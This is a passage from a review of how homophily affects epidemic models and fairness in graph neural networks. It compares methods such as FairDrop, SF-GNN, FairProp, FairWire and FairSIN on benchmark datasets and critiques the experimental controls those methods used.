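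COVID-19 vaccines did not block infection completely, so the effect would have been less clear in practice. *The role of vaccine status homophily in the COVID-19 pandemic* (Are, Card and Colijn, 2024) therefore examined transmission under both high and low vaccine efficacy. *Effect of homophily and correlation of beliefs on COVID-19* (Kadelka and McCombs, 2021) modelled several behaviours together and found substantially worse outcomes when people with similar beliefs mixed with one another and when vaccination, other precautions and personal risk were correlated.

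*Impact of homophily in adherence to anti-epidemic measures* (Bentkowski and Gubiec, 2025) found in simulations that greater separation between people who take precautions and people who don't could increase infections among those who do. This happened only when infected people who took precautions were much less likely to pass on the disease, and only in networks where people's friends tended to know one another. A model that records only how often the two groups meet could therefore miss the effect.

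Clusters of vaccinated and unvaccinated people may follow lines of race or education, even though vaccination status is not itself a sensitive attribute. *Transmission of Vaccination Attitudes and Uptake Based on Social Contagion Theory*, a scoping review, found that four of the five studies that reported on homophily observed it, and that race or ethnicity shaped the networks. As in the earlier example of smokers, the clustering alone does not show what caused it. If unvaccinated people live in the same area with no clinic nearby, treating low uptake as a preference would blame them for a lack of access.

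### Using the models to reveal inequality

The review *Human Mobility in Epidemic Modeling* (2025) lists demographic and socioeconomic bias in mobility data as a critical limitation. Abandoning the data would not make policy neutral, however, because a model without it could not represent existing inequality. Tizzoni and colleagues argue that models which assign everyone the same risk can lead to uniform interventions that favour one group over another.

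Mobility data can also help identify areas with poor access to vaccines. *Identifying Areas with Low Access to the COVID-19 Vaccine* compared two ways of finding such areas among Oregon's census tracts. One adapted a standard definition of areas with poor access to food, and the other used people's movements. The tracts identified from movements had higher rates of poverty and unemployment, more people without health insurance, and larger shares of older people and of American Indian and Alaska Native people. Nie and colleagues propose using such information to plan shuttles from minority neighbourhoods to vaccination sites and jobs. Shuttles to jobs would also create new contacts through which infection could spread, so planners would have to weigh that risk against better access.

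Models can also test policies outside medicine. Richard and Lipsitch describe a simulation by Nande and colleagues in which evicted families moved in with other households. Evicting an additional 1% of households each month raised infections by about 4%, and the risk rose more in poorer neighbourhoods. With the simulation, researchers can trace a group's extra infections to a specific decision that a city could reverse. They could not do this if they knew only that poor neighbourhoods have more cases.

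Tizzoni and colleagues distinguish between models that include inequality only through mobility data and models that represent social groups explicitly. They argue that only the second kind lets researchers investigate how the inequality arises and test ways to prevent it. Such models need data on contacts and infections for each group, which were scarce when they would have been most useful. By September 2020, New York was the only US state reporting race for all its COVID-19 cases. In other states, an analyst could not have checked whether a forecast that matched the total number of cases perfectly was too low for one group and too high for another.

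## Experiments that change the edges or the learning rule

Most of the evidence so far shows homophilous edges and unequal outcomes occurring together. Interventions offer a stronger test. If biased edges cause unfair predictions, reducing the bias while holding other things fixed should make the predictions fairer.

Removing biased edges is difficult to do while holding other things fixed, because it also reduces the number of edges. A graph neural network then averages over fewer neighbours, which can change its predictions whichever edges are removed. A good experiment therefore compares the result with that of removing the same number of edges at random. The MLP, which uses no edges, is another baseline. Most of the methods below aim to make predictions fairer rather than to test a causal claim, so their experiments often change several things at once.

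### Dropping edges within groups

Spinelli, Scardapane and colleagues (2021), in *FairDrop*, proposed training a model on thinned copies of a graph that keep more edges between groups than within them. Each pass through the training data has three steps:

1. Mark every pair of nodes from different groups with a 1 and every pair from the same group with a 0.
2. Flip each mark with probability ½ − δ, where δ lies between 0 and ½.
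3. Train on the edges whose mark is now 1, then return to the full graph and start again.

FairDrop keeps an edge between groups with probability ½ + δ and an edge within a group with probability ½ − δ. Spinelli and colleagues set δ to 0.25 in their main experiments and to 0, which removes half of all edges at random, as a control. Among the ten people in groups A and B, a δ of 0.25 keeps, on average, three of the 12 friendships within groups and three of the four between them. The within-group share drops from 75% to 50%, close to the 47% expected from random placement. The control does not quite match FairDrop in the number of edges, since it keeps eight friendships on average instead of six.

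The main test was link prediction on three citation networks, with a paper's topic used as a proxy for a sensitive attribute. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between the rate at which a GCN predicted links within topics and the rate at which it predicted links between topics.

| Network | Full graph | Random removal | FairDrop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 53.5 | 56.4 | 52.9 |
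| Citeseer | 42.6 | 44.9 | 42.6 |
| PubMed | 43.9 | 43.7 | 42.5 |

FairDrop did better than random removal on all three networks, but only slightly better than keeping the full graph. With a graph attention network, it lowered the gap by 6.0 points on Cora-ML and 4.9 on PubMed and raised it by 0.5 on Citeseer. Accuracy did not fall. On Cora-ML, the AUC (the chance that a model ranks a real link above a non-link) rose from 88.0% to 90.1% whether edges were removed by FairDrop or at random.

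The effects are small for such a large change in the edges. One likely reason is that the features are words from each paper's abstract, so a model can infer its topic without any edges. Papers also mostly cite others on the same topic, so an accurate model will have a large gap.

A second test used friendships among 4,039 Facebook users, with gender as the sensitive attribute. After FairDrop, classifiers that predicted each user's gender from their learned representation were right 50–51% of the time, no better than chance. But a neural network given the representations of both people in a friendship predicted their genders with 99% accuracy. Each user appears in about 44 friendships, so the network may have recognised people from its training data.

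### Filtering edges during message passing

SF-GNN, the method in *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks*, weakens within-group edges that could spread group information widely. These are the within-group edges that either touch a well-connected node (a hub) or join two people who share a neighbour. During message passing, the model ignores each of these edges with a probability of 10–30% and otherwise multiplies its message by 0.7 to 0.9. Training also penalizes any difference between the groups' average predicted scores.

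The cut-off for a hub lies between the 40th and 60th percentiles of degree, so roughly half of all nodes count as hubs. Because an edge needs to touch only one hub, the rule probably covers most within-group edges.

The paper compares SF-GNN with ten other models on five datasets. SF-GNN had a smaller parity gap than the GCN on all five. On Income, a census dataset with race as the sensitive attribute, the gap fell from 14.7 to 3.4 points while accuracy rose from 64% to 75%. But the paper also tests changes to one part of the method at a time, and those results suggest that the filter contributed little to the improvement. The table gives the parity gaps.

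| Dataset | Full method | Random filter | No filter | No fairness penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBA | 2.3 | 7.4 | 9.2 | 6.5 |
| German | 3.1 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| Credit | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 8.9 |
| Income | 3.4 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 21.8 |
| Pokec-n | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

Filtering the same number of edges at random worked at least as well on every dataset except NBA, and on three of the five datasets the gap was smaller with no filter. The NBA result supports the filter only weakly, because the NBA test set is half the size of Dai and Wang's. Changing one prediction can therefore move the gap by nearly four points, though the figures average ten runs.

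The fairness penalty made the largest difference, especially on Income and Credit. The higher accuracy also came from parts of the model other than the filter, since the version without a filter was 72.1% accurate on NBA, compared with 62.5% for the GCN. The paper nevertheless credits "targeted structural filtering" for the gains. The comparison does not include a version with neither the filter nor the penalty, which would have shown what filtering achieves by itself.

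### Changing the propagation step

*FairProp* leaves the edges alone and changes how information moves along them. It builds on APPNP, a graph neural network that makes an initial prediction from each person's features and then smooths these predictions over the graph. The full procedure is:

1. An ordinary neural network turns each person's features into a starting representation, h⁰, without using any edges.
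2. Each person's new representation is (1 − γ) × (a weighted combination of their own and their neighbours' current representations) + γ × h⁰. In most of the classification experiments, γ was 0.1.
3. Each person's representation shifts by the overall mean minus the mean of their group.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat a fixed number of times, and the final representations produce the predictions.

Suppose that after step 2 the six members of A average 0.6 and the four members of B average −0.6. The overall mean is 0.12, so step 3 lowers everyone in A by 0.48 and raises everyone in B by 0.72. Both groups then average 0.12. The smaller group always moves further because it has fewer members and so contributes less to the overall mean.

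Repeating steps 2 and 3 solves a precise problem. Among all sets of representations with equal group means, it finds the one that minimises

γ × (squared distance from the starting representations) + (1 − γ) × (squared differences between linked nodes, scaled by degree).

The paper proves that the procedure converges to the single best solution. Shifting the groups only once, at the end, would also equalise the means but would ignore the graph. The paper shows in a simplified case that the loss of accuracy from this single shift falls almost entirely on the minority.

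The table gives accuracy and then the parity gap, averaged over 20 runs.

| Dataset | APPNP | FairProp |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | 80.9%, 3.5 | 80.8%, 0.4 |
| Recidivism | 67.1%, 18.4 | 66.8%, 3.5 |
| Pokec-z | 67.6%, 5.2 | 67.2%, 0.7 |
| Pokec-n | 67.7%, 6.6 | 67.3%, 0.2 |

The two models differ only in step 3, so this comparison is cleaner than the one between SF-GNN and the GCN. It shows that changing the learning rule can remove most of the parity gap with little loss of accuracy. It does not show that edges caused the gap, because step 3 removes differences between group means whether they come from edges or from features. Removing edges at random would not establish the cause either. Applying the same shift to a network that uses no edges would be a more informative control.

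Performance dropped more in one test where the model predicted a number instead of a category. On the German dataset, FairProp reduced the gap between the groups' average predictions from 0.089 to exactly zero, which follows from the algebra, but the average error rose from 0.404 to 0.481.

Equal means also do not guarantee equal decisions. Suppose everyone in A scores 0.4, while half of B scores 0 and half scores 0.8. Both groups average 0.4, but a bank that approves scores above 0.5 approves nobody in A and half of B. The paper's analysis accounts for this, because its limit on the parity gap depends on the spread within each group as well as on the means.

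### Generating a less biased graph

Another option is to train on an artificial graph generated by a diffusion model. Noise is added to a real graph in many steps, and a neural network learns to reverse them. The network can then produce new graphs from pure noise.

In *FairWire*, Kose and Shen (2024) first tested whether ordinary diffusion models amplify bias. They trained link predictors on generated graphs and evaluated them on real links. They grouped nodes by paper topic in Cora and Citeseer, and by product category in two networks of Amazon products. The gap between predictions for nodes in the same group and for nodes in different groups rose from 27.7 to 35.7 points on Cora and from 29.1 to 37.6 on Citeseer, but by less than one point on the Amazon networks.

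They then added a penalty during training. For each group, it compares

(expected edges within the group) / (size of the group)

with

(expected edges to other groups) / (number of people outside the group),

and adds up the differences. The penalty reaches zero when edges are equally dense within and between groups, apart from the small error of counting each person as their own potential friend. It therefore pursues much the same goal as the fairness limits that Navarro and colleagues used when estimating a graph.

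With the penalty, the gap fell from 35.7 to 12.9 points on Cora and from 33.5 to 25.3 on Amazon Photo, while the AUC dropped by less than one point. On Citeseer, a weak penalty halved the gap to 18.4 and lowered the AUC by about one point. A penalty ten times as strong cut the gap to 7.0 but lowered the AUC by nearly nine points.

This experiment supports one link in the causal chain fairly well, because less biased training edges led to less biased predicted edges. But since the outcome was a set of edges, the experiment provides little evidence about loans or jobs. Kose and Shen compared their method with other fairness methods but not with deleting edges at random.

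In *Mitigating topology biases in Graph Diffusion via Counterfactual Intervention*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested generated graphs on decisions about people. Their method, FairGDiff, estimates whether an edge would still exist if the two people's group memberships were different. For two women, for example, it looks for a woman and a man who are as similar to them as possible in other respects. It uses such matches to build a second, counterfactual graph, and the diffusion model learns from both.

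Training a GCN on the generated graphs instead of the originals reduced its parity gap from 7.2 to 1.8 points on NBA, from 2.8 to 1.9 on Pokec-n and from 3.7 to 1.6 on Pokec-z. Accuracy fell by 4.0, 1.2 and 1.0 points, respectively. Ordinary diffusion was about as inaccurate on NBA, so nearly all of the loss there came from replacing the original graph with a generated one. The baselines included FairDrop and three other fairness methods, but again not random edge removal.

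In this experiment, though, the original edges had done little harm. The MLP, which ignores edges, had gaps of 7.5, 3.0 and 2.6 points, so adding the edges increased the gap only on Pokec-z. FairGDiff's smaller gaps cannot come only from undoing that harm. Evenly mixed neighbours can also blur group differences in the features, as in the earlier calculation, where the signal vanished at 50%.

One of the paper's measures of edge bias is also uninformative for large networks. It divides the probability that two members of the same group are unlinked by the probability that two members of different groups are unlinked, and a fair graph scores 1. Pokec scored 1.000 before any correction, but almost every pair in such a sparse network is unlinked. Pokec-z would score about 0.999 even with region as the sensitive attribute, when 95% of edges fall within groups.

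In these tests, ordinary diffusion slightly reduced the parity gap on all three datasets, which conflicts with Kose and Shen's result. But in a different training setup, it raised the gap on NBA from 9.6 to 22.8 points. Whether generated graphs amplify bias seems to depend on the dataset and the task.

### When later papers repeat the tests

Later papers that used FairDrop as a baseline got very different results. The table lists the gaps by year of publication. The 2026 paper tested two settings.

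| Year | Task | Groups | Without FairDrop | With FairDrop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Links in Cora-ML | Topics | 53.5 | 52.9 |
| 2024 | Links in Cora | Topics | 27.0 | 7.9 |
| 2021 | Links in Citeseer | Topics | 42.6 | 42.6 |
| 2024 | Links in Citeseer | Topics | 27.4 | 13.8 |
| 2026 | Users' field of work in Pokec-z | Gender | 3.7 | 4.5 and 10.8 |

Kose and Shen found a much larger benefit from FairDrop than the original FairDrop paper did, while Wang and colleagues found that it made predictions on Pokec-z less fair and about five percentage points less accurate. The papers used different models, versions of the data and settings, so none exactly replicates another. The Pokec-z result may also reflect the choice of attribute. If Pokec users do not mostly befriend people of their own gender, dropping same-gender friendships removes information without correcting any bias.

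FairWire's results also vary between papers. Kose and Shen reported that using their penalty directly in link prediction reduced the AUC on Cora from 94.4% to 92.2%. When *FairProp* tested FairWire, its AUC on Cora was 81.1%, against 90.8% for APPNP. The gap for a model with no fairness intervention was only 3.1 points in *FairProp*, compared with 27.0 in Kose and Shen's paper and 53.5 in the FairDrop paper. Part of the difference arises because *FairProp* averages predicted probabilities instead of counting yes-or-no predictions. A reduction of a few points can therefore remove nearly the whole gap in one paper but only a small part of it in another.

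### Losing information that the task needs

Edges within a group often carry useful information. In the Sport data, racial homophily comes from players following others in their own sport, so deleting edges between players of the same race would also delete many of the edges that reveal which sport someone plays. *FairSIN* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) argued that dropping edges and masking features both remove useful information, and proposed adding information instead.

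FairSIN averages the features of a person's neighbours from the other group, multiplies the result by δ (unrelated to FairDrop's δ), and adds it to the person's own features. If a proxy feature averages +1 in A and −1 in B, members of A end up with 1 − δ on average and members of B with δ − 1. The difference between the group averages disappears at δ = 1 and reverses above 1.

However, many people have no neighbours from another group. Pokec-n users have 16.5 friends on average, of whom 0.73 come from the other region, so at least 27% of users have none. FairSIN trains a small neural network to estimate the missing averages. The full version repeats the addition in every layer. It also trains a second network to predict people's groups and penalises the model when the predictions are correct.

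With a GCN, FairSIN reduced the parity gap from 3.8 to 0.6 points on Pokec-n, from 4.0 to 1.5 on Pokec-z and from 6.9 to 4.6 on Bail. Accuracy rose slightly on all three. The rival methods that masked features or dropped edges usually lost accuracy, which supports the argument. But FairSIN has additional networks, so some of its accuracy may come from a larger model.

A simpler variant, which only increases the weight of edges between groups, gives more direct evidence about edges. It lowered the parity gap in seven of nine combinations of dataset and model. However, the average reduction was only 0.3 points, and Yang and colleagues did not try increasing the weights of random edges.

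*Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* ran FairSIN and found a larger parity gap than the GCN's on NBA and German, almost the same gap on Pokec-n (1.59 against 1.56), and a much smaller one on Credit and Income. Its Pokec-n task was probably different from Yang and colleagues', because the GCN was 85% accurate in this experiment and only 69% accurate in theirs.

The amount of information lost through filtering seems to depend on how strong the filter is. SF-GNN's mild filter did not reduce accuracy on any of the five datasets, whereas FairDrop lowered it by four to seven points on Pokec-n in tests by Wang and colleagues. Information loss is therefore a good reason to avoid deleting many edges, but a weak objection to reducing their weight slightly.

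### Erasing ties that people rely on

A friendship within a group may be real and valuable even if it adds to a statistical bias. FairDrop and SF-GNN treat a minority's support network the same way as an exclusive circle within the majority. At δ = 0.25, FairDrop's copies contain on average less than one of the three friendships within B. A charity that used such a copy to plan peer support would miss most of the people B's members turn to.

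The usual reply is that FairDrop alters only temporary copies of the graph, so people keep their real connections and the model trains on a new selection of edges in every pass. This is a good answer for a bank predicting repayments, where the edges only provide information, but it is less convincing for a contact recommender. If a newly arrived refugee is looking for people who speak her language, a model that has learned to discount ties between speakers of the same language may stop suggesting them.

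An organisation can sometimes pursue fairness without editing the graph's edges. FairProp keeps all the edges, and diversity seeding changes who receives information first without changing who knows whom. Both methods suit cases where the ties are accurate and the problem is how an algorithm uses them.

### When nobody has recorded the groups

All the methods above require people's sensitive attributes during training. FairProp also requires them when it makes predictions, because the shift in step 3 depends on each person's group. That could be a legal problem, since two people from different groups would receive different adjustments even if their records and friends were identical.

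Organisations often lack this information. In *fair GNN-WOD* (2025), Wang, Liu and colleagues gave the example of American lenders, whom the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau requires to be fair without asking applicants for their race, religion or sex. Applicants may also withhold such details, as a woman applying for a software job might if she fears discrimination.

The method first infers the missing attribute from people's features and edges. It then splits each representation into several parts, identifies the part that carries group information, and tries to remove that information while keeping whatever helps the task. The paper reports fairer predictions than competing methods on three datasets, with similar accuracy.

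They also identify two risks of inferring groups. First, the inference may draw on the outcome, for example by guessing an applicant's race from whether the bank approved the loan. The method counters this by penalising any statistical dependence between the inferred information and the outcome. Second, a model may appear fair only because it assigns people to the wrong groups. Suppose a bank approves four of the six members of A and one of the four members of B, a gap of 42 percentage points. If the model swaps the group labels of one approved member of A and one rejected member of B, the approval rate becomes 50% in both groups, although no decision has changed.

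Wrong guesses about people's groups can hide unfairness even when the errors are unrelated to the decisions. In the earlier calculation, averaging over ten neighbours identified the correct group for 81% of people when 80% of neighbours came from their own group. With errors of this kind and groups of equal size, a true gap of 20 points would appear as about 12. Inference from edges also works worst for people whose friends come from different groups. It can also reveal something that a person deliberately kept private, even if the purpose is to protect them.

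Generated data could limit how many organisations handle real sensitive attributes. FairWire produces artificial ones along with its graphs, so other researchers can train fair models without seeing the originals. Someone still has to collect the real attributes to train the generator.

### Balanced edges with unequal decisions

The edges in the Bail data, which *FairProp* calls Recidivism, are nearly balanced by race, but a model's predictions can still have a large parity gap. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, the GCN had a gap of 6.9 points, and increasing the weight of edges between races reduced it only to 6.6. In *FairProp*, APPNP had a gap of 18.4 points. Most of the gap must therefore come from the features, the labels or the way the model uses them.

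Reducing the parity gap can also widen the opportunity gap. On German, SF-GNN had a smaller parity gap than the GCN (3.1 points against 6.5) but a larger opportunity gap (6.4 against 4.2).
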